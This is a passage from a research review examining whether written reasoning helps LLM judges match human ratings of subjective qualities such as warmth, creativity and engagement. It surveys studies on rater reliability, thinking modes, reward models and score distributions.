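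With chain of thought, the judge's preference for reasoning models' stories looks closer to that of readers, who gave those stories 58.0% of their votes on the five qualities. Some of the change comes from ties, which push the figure towards 50% whether or not the judge rates stories more like a person would. On authenticity, the judge gave equal scores in 52 of the 60 pairs when it used chain of thought. But it also preferred the ordinary model's story 30 times, up from 3 without chain of thought, so ties don't explain the whole change. The paper doesn't report whether readers agreed with those 30 verdicts, so it is unclear whether chain of thought corrected the judge or just made it less consistent.

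### How readers' disagreement limits agreement

The seven readers agreed with one another on 53.8% of choices, barely more than chance. So no judge model can agree closely with all of them, and even their average is an unreliable standard to measure a model against.

If each rating is a shared impression plus something particular to the reader, the reliability of an average is the share of its variation that comes from the shared impression. With a reliability of *r* for one reader, the reliability of an average over *k* readers is

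R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

A judge model that perfectly captured the readers' shared impression would be expected to correlate with their average at √R, not 1. The November version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports reliabilities for one reader and for all seven. The last column is derived from these.

| Quality | One reader | Average of seven | Highest expected correlation |
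|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Emotional effect | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Engagement | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Authenticity | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Narrative complexity | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Low reliability also makes the effect of reasoning harder to detect. The observed correlation is roughly the judge's correlation with the shared impression multiplied by √R. If reasoning raised the judge's correlation with the shared impression by 0.10, the observed correlation for narrative complexity would rise by only 0.035. A test with few readers who disagree a lot can therefore show no difference even when reasoning noticeably helps or harms the judgments.

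The November version also revised the comparison with the older stories. In September the researchers reported that readers' agreement had an alpha of about 0.72 on the older stories and 0.070 on the new ones. They now give the reliability of the average of five readers, which is 0.60 on the older stories and about 0.27 on the new ones, still a large drop but a smaller one. The margins of error around the readers' overall preferences are also wider in November and no longer rule out an even split between GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

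Bavaresco and colleagues estimate an "upper bound" for each task by correlating one rater's answers with the combined answers of all the raters. This is a useful benchmark but not a true limit, because a good model can match the combined answers better than a single person does. On the recipes, GPT-4o reached 0.78 against a bound of 0.65. The human raters barely agreed on reply quality in Topical Chat (their alpha was 0.08), so a fall from 0.26 to 0.22 on that task is very weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

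Averaging over several texts also improves agreement between human and judge ratings. When Contreras compared the two on single chatbot replies, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each chatbot raised the guardedness correlation to 0.78. A test of reasoning could therefore find good agreement when comparing how guarded chatbots are overall, but much weaker agreement when comparing single replies.

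Human reference scores are sometimes wrong. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) looks at the 20 essays on which a model and crowd workers differed most about how much empathy the writer expressed. Three of the researchers chose between the two scores without knowing where each came from, and the majority preferred the model's score for 18 of the essays. The researchers picked extreme cases and did the judging themselves, so this doesn't show that the model was better in general. But if an analysis moved a judge model's ratings away from crowd scores like these, the lower agreement could reflect better judgments.

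### Formality and unstated meaning

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the same judge model with and without reasoning on human ratings of politeness, formality, empathy or sarcasm. The nearest work on formality is a thesis by Ranade (2025), *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities*. In it, models tended to err on the formal side, and both people and models performed significantly better with a reference scale. This gives some support to the idea that a clear scale can counteract a model's assumptions, whether or not the model reasons.

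Two tests of social understanding vary the amount of reasoning, although their questions have right answers. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means, apparently because the model could reconsider a literal reading. That might help with sarcasm, and it fits the gain on emotion that *PerSo* found for its largest model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer deliberation went with more errors on questions about other people's beliefs and intentions. Hard questions could cause both the longer deliberation and the errors, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, so the deliberation itself probably caused some of the errors.

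### When giving reasons makes judgments worse

People can also judge less well when they explain themselves. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams, and those who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and their choices matched expert opinion less well if they had analyzed their reasons or rated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. The second effect would be a risk for judge models that rate named dimensions one by one. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge, though, that a changed opinion could be better informed. Schooler (2014) notes that a related finding, that describing a face makes it harder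 to recognize later, has sometimes been difficult to replicate.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used findings about when deliberation harms people's performance to predict where chain of thought would harm models. They tested six kinds of task on which people do worse after deliberating, and chain of thought clearly harmed models on three. In one of these, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and had to decide whether a new string followed it too. Chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed. On another of the six, where the model had to combine many features into a preference, chain of thought improved performance, perhaps because a model can keep all the features in memory and a person can't.

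Judging personality and style can involve both recognizing patterns and combining features. Readers often hear sarcasm without being able to say what gave it away, much as people recognize a pattern they can't describe. Deciding how conscientious someone is requires combining evidence, such as weighing a checklist against two missed invoices and a pair of phone calls. The research on people therefore suggests that reasoning could harm the first kind of rating and help the second, and a test that averaged over both might find no effect.

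## Reasoning learned in training or from human raters

In most of the tests so far, researchers prompted a judge model to reason. They can also change how a model reasons or give it something new to reason from. These options are easy to confuse, so the short office email that staff rated a 4 for warmth will serve as an example.

In thinking mode, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train this ability largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so more thinking doesn't teach the model what these staff find warm. Training a judge model on human preferences can, because the training data pairs many emails with the staff's ratings. Researchers can also give the model people's reasons for their ratings. For example, one colleague might explain the rating of 4 by saying that a quick reply with a definite date is considerate.

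### Thinking switched on and off

The cleanest way to measure the effect of thinking is to run the same model with thinking on and off, which requires a model that still allows both. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, where a judge model picks the better of two replies. Many of the worse replies have a definite fault, such as a factual error or unsafe advice. The table shows accuracy without and with thinking.

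| Parameters | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Thinking raised each model's accuracy by about 10 points on average. The gain was 19 to 21 points in the Reasoning category (mathematics and programming), but at most 3.5 points on Safety. For the two larger models, a written rubric worked better on Safety than thinking did, giving accuracies of 84.5% and 95.3%. Jayarao and colleagues point out that a good refusal depends on a policy, which the rubric states. Judging warmth may be similar. If raters follow a standard that the model doesn't know, describing it could help more than letting the model think for longer.

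Thinking also made the largest model's verdicts less sensitive to distractions. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, such as a claim that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, the verdicts were 93.8% consistent if the model thought first and 89.2% if it did not. When they padded the worse reply, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%. This could matter for ratings of warmth, where a stray kind remark might sway the judge, although a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

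*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) included judgments closer to style. Judge models compared two replies to a question about an image, one criterion at a time. For open-ended replies, such as captions and stories, the criteria included clarity and expressiveness. Other replies were worked solutions to problems with right answers. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people, again without thinking and then with it.

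| Judge model | Open-ended replies | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 59.1 → 61.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 54.2 → 60.6 | 56.9 → 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | 65.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 65.5 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 |

The smaller models gained more than the larger ones, and they gained less on open-ended replies than on worked solutions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models already follow the criteria without extra thinking. However, only InternVL3.5 is the same model with and without thinking, and its gains are small enough to be due to chance. The two Qwen3-VL versions were trained differently. The prompt also required every judge to justify its verdict before giving it, so the study measures what thinking adds when judges already write an explanation.

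Thinking seemed to reduce the halo effect in the smaller models. In many pairs, people preferred one reply on some criteria and the other reply on others. Without thinking, the smaller Qwen3-VL detected such a split in only 34% of the open-ended cases, and otherwise chose the same winner for the conflicting criteria. With thinking, it detected 67%. Thinking also raised the smaller InternVL3.5's rate from 45% to 62%, but hardly changed the larger models' rates. Putting all the criteria into one prompt lowered GPT-4o's rate from 66% to 39%.

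The thinking comparison has no separate results for expressiveness, the criterion closest to style. In the main results, GPT-4o agreed with people on expressiveness 76.2% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the reasoning model o3 and 58.6% for the reasoning model GPT-5. Both reasoning models were better than GPT-4o at penalizing invented details. Because these are different models, the results are only weak evidence that thinking is better suited to checking for invented details than to judging expression.

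*How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) tested this more directly, using 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches that people had rated for creativity. Three models (GLM-5v Turbo, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) rated all of them from 1 to 5, once with thinking off and once with it on. The prompt was the same both times and asked only for a number, so with thinking off the models gave a score without writing any reasoning first.

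Without thinking, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.64 for the images and 0.49 to 0.60 for the sketches. Thinking did not improve agreement. The models had room to improve on the images, because the human raters' reliability of 0.66 would allow a correlation of at least about 0.81.

These results fit the pattern in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), which examined individual verdicts with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, made little difference when surface cues already revealed the answer, and made verdicts worse when it introduced irrelevant considerations. A creative sketch or a warm email contains little to verify.

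### Creative writing without obvious errors

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which uses 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts to test judgments of writing when there are few errors to find. Twenty language models wrote poems, stories, speeches, product reviews and other pieces. An automatic filter removed about 15% of these for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't too far apart.

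The matching is imperfect. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). Texts with awkward wording, or even in the wrong language, can also receive a score of 1, so in some pairs one text may still contain plain errors that the other lacks.

In 53.9% of cases on average, fourteen general-purpose models with no special training as judges picked the text that people preferred, but accuracy varied widely between models. In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro was right 68.7% of the time, while the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than chance, at 48.1% and 49.3%.

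Across 14 models, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between reasoning ability and accuracy. They conclude that chain of thought doesn't inherently improve judgments of subjective quality, but the correlation is weak evidence for this. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. They also count DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as standard models, though both reason before answering, and they asked every model for a justification. The poor results of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are more informative because they show that a strong reasoning model can still be a poor judge of writing.

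### Reasoning or preference training

Ying and colleagues also tested seven reward models, which developers use to score texts when training other models. Four output a score directly. The other three, from the RM-R1 family, write out their reasoning first. The table shows how often each model favored the text that people preferred.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
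| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The paper's headline comparison, 81.8% for models that reason against 52.7% for models that don't, sets one model's result in English against an average over four models and both languages. In English alone, the three models that reason average 67.0% and those that don't average 52.3%. The two weaker reasoning models did no better in English than RM-Mistral-7B. The English results probably also contain a copying error, because AceMath and the larger Skywork model have identical results in seven of the eight genres.

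It isn't clear whether the best model's accuracy comes from reasoning or from preference training, because its training combined the two. According to *RM-R1* (2025), these models first learn to reason from high-quality synthetic examples and then train on preference data with reinforcement learning. Reasoning alone can't explain the result, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were at chance. Most of the direct scorers, which had also learned to score responses, were near chance too.

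Combining both kinds of training doesn't reliably work either. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B had both and reached only 56.8%. It is the same size as the best model and started from a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, so extra reasoning training can't explain the best model's higher score. Xiong and colleagues found that such training can even make models worse at part of the task. After further training on visual reasoning problems, three models became less sensitive to conflicts between criteria when they judged other models' solutions.

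To separate the two influences, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same human judgments, with and without reasoning. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Through the Judge's Eyes*.

### Reconstructing the raters' reasons

Most collections of human ratings contain no reasons, because writing them down takes much longer than choosing a number. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed plausible reasons using rejection sampling, which means generating many candidates and discarding those that fail a test. Suppose people rated a story's complexity as 2 out of 5:

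1. A reasoning model reads the story and the raters' instructions, but not their rating. It writes 16 separate analyses, each ending in a rating.
2. The researchers discard every analysis that doesn't end in a 2.
3. They keep the first remaining analysis and pair it with the story and the human rating as a training example. If no analysis ends in a 2, they can't use the story.

If a share *p* of the model's analyses end in the human rating, the chance that at least one of the 16 does so is

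1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

When *p* is only 0.1, this is still 81%. The method can therefore find an analysis for many ratings that the model would rarely give on its own. But the test checks only the number, so an analysis can pass by luck or for a reason that no rater had. An analysis that passes is compatible with the human rating but doesn't record how any rater reached it.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to write such an analysis followed by a rating. For comparison, they trained the same model on the ratings alone. The table shows agreement with people on some of the eight tasks, measured by Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs of texts that the model ranks in the same order as people, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order.

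| Quality rated | Before training | Trained on ratings alone | Trained on analyses and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of stories | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| Engagement of stories | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Student essays overall | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Fluency of news summaries | 0.275 | 0.167 | 0.319 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

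On average, training on ratings helped only when they came with analyses. This suggests that the reasoning contributed something beyond the preference data, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The model trained with analyses learned one task at a time, while the ratings-only version seems to have learned all of them together. The starting model had also learned to reason before answering, and training it to give bare ratings removed that habit. A model without that habit might learn more from ratings alone.

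Engagement, or how involved a reader feels, is the most subjective of the eight qualities, and training with analyses did worst on it. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of good examples. The drop to 0.048 may have been partly chance, since analyses from a different generator gave 0.179 and the score of a different starting model barely changed (0.305 to 0.292). Still, no trained version ranked stories by engagement better than its untrained original. Readers' reasons for finding a story engaging may vary too much for a small model to learn a common pattern. The researchers had already left out the stories on which raters disagreed most, so the problem could be worse in practice.

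The reconstructed reasons were more useful for rating engagement when the researchers used them to improve the instructions. A model summarized some of the analyses as a step-by-step procedure and used their typical criticisms to describe stories at each rating level. In the original instructions, a complexity rating of 2 meant "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new instructions added that these elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected.

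Four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, then rated the texts with the old and new instructions. Their average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361 over all tasks, and from 0.303 to 0.380 for engagement. For engagement, tau was 0.372 with only the new procedure and 0.380 with only the new descriptions, so either change worked about as well as both. The models' agreement with one another about engagement fell from 0.88 to 0.81. They may previously have shared a bias that the vaguer instructions left in place.

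Zhang and colleagues also tried explanations from a model that already knew the human rating. For engagement, instructions based on these explanations gave a tau of 0.330, compared with 0.380 for instructions based on analyses written without the rating. For the correctness of chatbot replies, the two performed about equally well (0.376 and 0.370). Explanations written to fit a known score may be less useful when the quality is subjective, but a result from one task is weak evidence.

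### Reasons from the raters themselves

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used reasons from real people and tried to predict how a particular person would judge. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing one reply or "neutral". They then watched a replay of their own work and explained their decisions aloud.

Four models then predicted each person's judgments on 60 new pairs. The prompt contained one to eight examples of that person's earlier judgments. Some versions added the person's reasons, and others added a log of clicks and reading times. The table shows average accuracy. Random guessing among the three answers would score 0.333.

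| Information about the person | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.452 |
| Judgments | 0.501 | 0.489 |
| Judgments and reasons | 0.537 | 0.505 |
| Judgments and clicks | 0.492 | 0.457 |
| Judgments, reasons and clicks | 0.510 | 0.469 |

Reasons did better than judgments alone by 3.6 points on helpfulness and 1.6 points on harmlessness. He and colleagues report that reasons were significantly better than clicks, but do not report a significant difference between reasons and judgments alone. The best setup they recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons, did 5.8 points better on helpfulness and 9.9 points better on harmlessness than the same model with no examples.

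Average accuracy on helpfulness was 0.515 with the person's own examples and 0.471 with other annotators' examples on the same pairs, so adding examples from just anyone wouldn't have been enough. These averages combine the versions with and without reasons, so they don't show whether someone else's reasons would have worked as well.

The predictions still captured little of what made each person distinctive. They didn't significantly beat a rule that always predicts a person's most common answer. The design may partly explain this, because the examples balanced neutral and non-neutral judgments where possible, which hid how often the person chose "neutral". When someone disagreed with the majority, the models predicted that person's answer about 36% of the time, barely better than a random guess. Collecting the reasons also took about five times as long per item as logging clicks.

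Reasons produced a modest gain here, whereas expert reasoning in the examples hardly helped the best models with the emotion labels that Chochlakis and colleagues studied. This may be because their experts explained labels that other people had assigned, while these annotators explained their own choices. A person's own explanation can include preferences that nobody else would guess. It may also be partly a rationalization, as He and colleagues acknowledge, but it could still help predict that person's next judgment.

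### What useful reasoning would have to contain

Thinking helps most in mathematics and programming, where judgments depend on finding errors and a model can improve them by checking its own work. But the warmth of an email depends on how people respond to it, so reasoning about warmth has to include information about those people, such as which cues they notice, how much each cue counts and what separates a 3 from a 4 in their ratings.

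The judge model may not need to infer the raters' standards, because the prompt can state them. The safety rubric and the improved story instructions both did this, and both helped without any change to the model. Examples with reasons can do the same for a single rater. Preference training may be worthwhile when the standards are hard to put into words, but the engagement results suggest that it can fail in those cases too.

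None of these studies tested ratings of personality, warmth or formality. The closest subjects are creativity, engagement and expressiveness, along with identifying speakers in role-play, where reasoning models had mixed results. WritingPreferenceBench has a role-playing category, but its annotators judged the quality of the writing rather than how well it fit a character. The percentages also imply that the category has only 29 English pairs, of which the best reward model got 19 right.

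Researchers could test this directly by asking people to rate messages for warmth and explain each rating aloud. A judge model would then predict each person's ratings of new messages from examples of that person's ratings, shown alone, with the person's own reasons, or with someone else's reasons. If someone else's reasons helped as much as the person's own, a good shared rubric would probably be enough. If only the person's own reasons helped, a single standard of warmth would miss part of what readers respond to.

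## How written reasoning narrows and shifts the scores

A judge model can predict what a group of readers generally finds warm and still be uncertain whether a particular message deserves a 3 or a 4. If it gives a score without writing an analysis, its probabilities for the possible scores reflect that uncertainty. Writing an analysis first tends to remove much of the uncertainty before the model reaches the score, and it may also raise or lower scores overall.

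### One analysis out of many

As before, when the analysis comes first, the overall probability of a score is a weighted average over all the analyses the model might write:

p(score | text) = Σ p(analysis | text) × p(score | text, analysis)

In any one run, though, the model writes only one analysis, so the score is drawn from a single p(score | text, analysis) instead of the sum over all possible analyses. If that analysis calls a message "polite but businesslike", a 3 may be nearly certain, even if most other possible analyses would have led to a 4.

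How much this matters depends on how researchers turn the probabilities into a score. Suppose a judge model rates the warmth of two messages from 1 to 5 without writing an analysis, and assigns these invented probabilities:

| Message | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3 | 3.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.35 |

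The most likely score is 3 for both messages, so they tie by that measure. Weighting each score by its probability gives A a mean of 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.70, which is higher than B's.

Now suppose the model writes an analysis of each message, then puts 97% probability on a 3 both times. If A's other 3% is on 4, its mean is 3.03. If B has 2% on 2 and 1% on 4, its mean is 2.99. The gap has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.04, and a slightly different analysis could reverse their order.

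Averaging the scores from several analyses can restore the difference. Suppose each analysis makes one score almost certain, and the possible analyses of each message lead to the scores in the proportions shown in the table. For A, 45% would lead to a 3, 40% to a 4 and 15% to a 5. With one run per message, A would score higher 43% of the time, the messages would tie 37% of the time, and B would score higher 20% of the time. With 20 runs per message, A would have the higher average more than 90% of the time. The temperature has to be above zero, because otherwise the model would write much the same analysis in every run.

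The doubt in this example hasn't disappeared. It has moved from within each run to between runs:

total variance = average variance within an analysis + variance between the means of different analyses

A narrow score distribution after one analysis therefore doesn't show that the model would give the same score after another. Averaging scores across several analyses helps only if the analyses differ. If the model nearly always writes the same familiar argument, as Chochlakis and colleagues' results suggest it might, 20 runs will be little more informative than one.

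### Accuracy with and without an analysis

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured both the narrowing and its effect on accuracy. GPT-4o and three much smaller models, including Prometheus 2, which was trained as a judge, scored chatbot replies from 1 to 9. The replies came in pairs from RewardBench and from the part of MT-Bench on which all the human judges agreed. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the model scored the better reply higher, with ties counted as half.

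One prompt asked the judge for a short explanation before the score, and the other asked for only the score. For the three smaller models, the researchers wrote the start of the score-only answer so that the models could not add unrequested reasoning. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored each reply separately.

| Judge model | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, without | Mean score, with reasoning | Mean score, without |
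|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Using the mean instead of the most likely score raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points without reasoning, but only 2.3 points with it. Most of the benefit came from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs and Llama's in 35%, and the mean was correct for roughly 70% of those pairs. Where the most likely scores didn't tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. PRISM's use of label probabilities may have improved its judgments of character in a similar way.

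The score distributions were narrower with reasoning. With the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distributions on RewardBench was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without it. For Llama, the figures were 0.060 and 0.101. On the original nine-point scale, GPT-4o's figures are about 0.3 points and 0.8 points.

Wang and colleagues think this narrowing explains why reasoning hurt the smaller models, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's distributions narrowed more than Llama's, yet reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.6 points and Llama's by 6.6. GPT-4o's analyses may have been good enough to make up for the lost spread, while Llama's may have been poor. The study reports the spread for only these two judges, so we can't tell from it whether this is right.

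The judges also scored both replies in a single prompt. Across MT-Bench and four categories of RewardBench, this makes 40 comparisons using the mean, and accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of them. They reuse the same judges and texts, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments. Only the smaller models lost much accuracy with reasoning. When GPT-4o scored replies separately, it did better with reasoning in three of five comparisons.

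Unlike in scoring, reasoning helped the smaller models when they had to choose the better of two replies. Removing it lowered Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench from 75.4% to 33.4%. The last figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so Prometheus was systematically choosing the worse reply. Its developers had trained it to write feedback before a verdict, and giving a verdict alone may have been too unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is hard for a small model, so the help it gets from reasoning outweighs the information it loses. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench.

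This reversal helps reconcile the study with the gains that Jayarao and colleagues found on RewardBench. Their small Qwen models chose between two replies, and reasoning helped small models with that task in this study too. Their models had also learned to reason at length, whereas the judges in this study wrote a short explanation.

Some features of the test may have put reasoning at a disadvantage. The researchers tried only one reasoning prompt for each task and used one analysis per judgment instead of averaging over several. They also gave a reply the minimum score of 1 if they couldn't find a valid rating in the judge's output. That could happen more often when the judge wrote a free-form explanation first than when the researchers wrote the start of its output.

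RewardBench and MT-Bench test general quality, not personality or style. The scoring prompt covers helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities. Narrowing could matter more for warmth, because many ordinary messages are about equally warm and would get the same score. But it could matter less if small differences in a model's probabilities are only weakly related to how warm people find a message.

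### More consistent verdicts

Reasoning looks more useful in a study of consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that needs no human ratings. It has 650 questions with six answers each. Thirteen judge models compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. A verdict is inconsistent if swapping the order changes which answer wins, or turns a win into a tie.

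Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set. The judges normally explained their verdicts before giving them, but in one experiment the researchers told them to give only the verdict. The table shows the average share of inconsistent pairs across the 13 judges.

| Answers | With explanation | Without explanation | Judges less consistent without it |
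|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.7% | 16.6% | 10 of 13 |
| Hard | 41.3% | 43.6% | 7 of 13 |

Individual models changed a lot in both directions, which the hard averages don't show. Without explanations, inconsistency rose from 41% to 65% for Qwen3-30B but fell from 47% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation and the best ones can do without it. The pattern isn't that clear, since the much smaller Qwen3-4B hardly changed and GPT-4o mini became more consistent. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason internally before they reply, so the direct prompt probably removed only their visible explanations.

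Explanations could make a judge consistent by leading it to check the same things each time, or inconsistent by bringing in different criteria for different pairs. Feng and colleagues found some evidence of the latter. When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers, which limits how much the criteria can vary, inconsistency on the hard set fell by 16%.

A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. A judge that always called the longer message warmer would give the same verdict in either order and rank any set of messages coherently, but it would be wrong about every short, warm message. In SAGE, a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score.

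Feng and colleagues make two arguments for using consistency as a guide to accuracy. The first is that when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict must be wrong, so the number of changes needed to produce a coherent ranking is the minimum number of errors. This is true if the correct answers form a coherent ranking, but the actual number of errors could be higher. The second is that, across the 13 judges, inconsistency correlated with error rates on two tests with known answers (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89). Stronger models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce this correlation even if changing the prompt to make one model more consistent didn't make it more accurate. The experiment with direct verdicts didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the losses on RewardBench.

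The way researchers read off a score also affects consistency. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) checked how often a judge's separate scores for two replies conflicted with its direct comparison of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, this happened in 23.3% of pairs with printed scores on a five-point scale and in 17.1% with mean scores. They also prove that two different score distributions can have the same most likely score but different means, as messages A and B do. But the mean can't separate every pair of distributions, since a certain 3 and an even split between 2 and 4 both average 3.

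The same study found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contradicted itself in 58.8% of pairs, about twice as often as the ordinary version (29.7%). The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Because the two versions had different training, the comparison doesn't show how writing an analysis first would affect a single model.

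### Combining an analysis with a mean score

Researchers don't have to choose between an analysis and a mean score, because they can let the model write an analysis and then average over the score probabilities that follow it. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, trained judge models to do this. If r is the one analysis that the model writes about a text x, its score is

ŷ = Σ y × p(y | x, r), with the sum running over the scores y from 1 to 5

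This is only one term of the larger sum over analyses, and TRACT's training is meant to make that term informative. Ordinary training penalizes all wrong scores equally, so if the right score is 1, it penalizes probability on 5 no more than probability on 2. TRACT adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the mean score and the right one, which grows quickly for larger errors.

The training has two stages:

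1. The model learns from about 100,000 examples, each with an analysis and a score written by GPT-4.
2. The trained model writes its own analysis of each example. The researchers discard the score it gives and pair the analysis with the original score. They then train a fresh copy of the starting model on these new examples.

The table shows the average Pearson correlation between Mistral 7B's scores and the reference scores on four collections of chatbot replies, each with its own scoring rubrics.

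| Training | Analysis first | Score used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Printed | 0.488 |
| Ordinary | Yes | Printed | 0.557 |
| Squared error | No | Mean | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | Yes | Mean | 0.556 |
| TRACT, both stages | Yes | Mean | 0.650 |

Training for a mean score raised the correlation by 0.135 without any reasoning. Adding reasoning raised it by only another 0.027 after the second stage. After the first stage alone, the model that reasoned did considerably worse than the one that didn't.

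A further test explains why. After the first stage, the model's typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's analysis but 0.63 when it read its own. It had learned to derive scores from analyses better than any it could write. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the analyses it had trained on or new ones of its own. The small essay-scoring model that Do and colleagues trained to write its rationale first may have had a similar problem.

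The final gain from reasoning also varied across the test sets. TRACT had a higher correlation than the model that gave a mean score without an analysis on MT-Bench (0.555 versus 0.483, with 320 replies) and on another set of 320 (0.593 versus 0.567). The difference was very small on the two larger sets. One of those sets comes from the same GPT-4-generated collection as the training data, so the high agreement there (0.931) mostly shows that the model can imitate GPT-4.

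Chiang and colleagues also averaged scores over as many as five analyses. Averaging improved the judge with ordinary training, as expected from the example of messages A and B, but made little difference to TRACT. Perhaps TRACT's mean score already captured most of the model's uncertainty, or perhaps its score didn't depend much on which analysis it wrote. TRACT with one analysis still did better than the ordinary judge with several.

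TRACT requires a model's output probabilities, which companies don't always provide. For a closed model, researchers can run the reasoning prompt several times and average the printed scores, but this costs several times as much.

### Measuring a shift in level

So far, accuracy has meant putting two texts in the right order. That measure can't detect score drift, which is a general rise or fall in scores when only the reasoning instruction changes.

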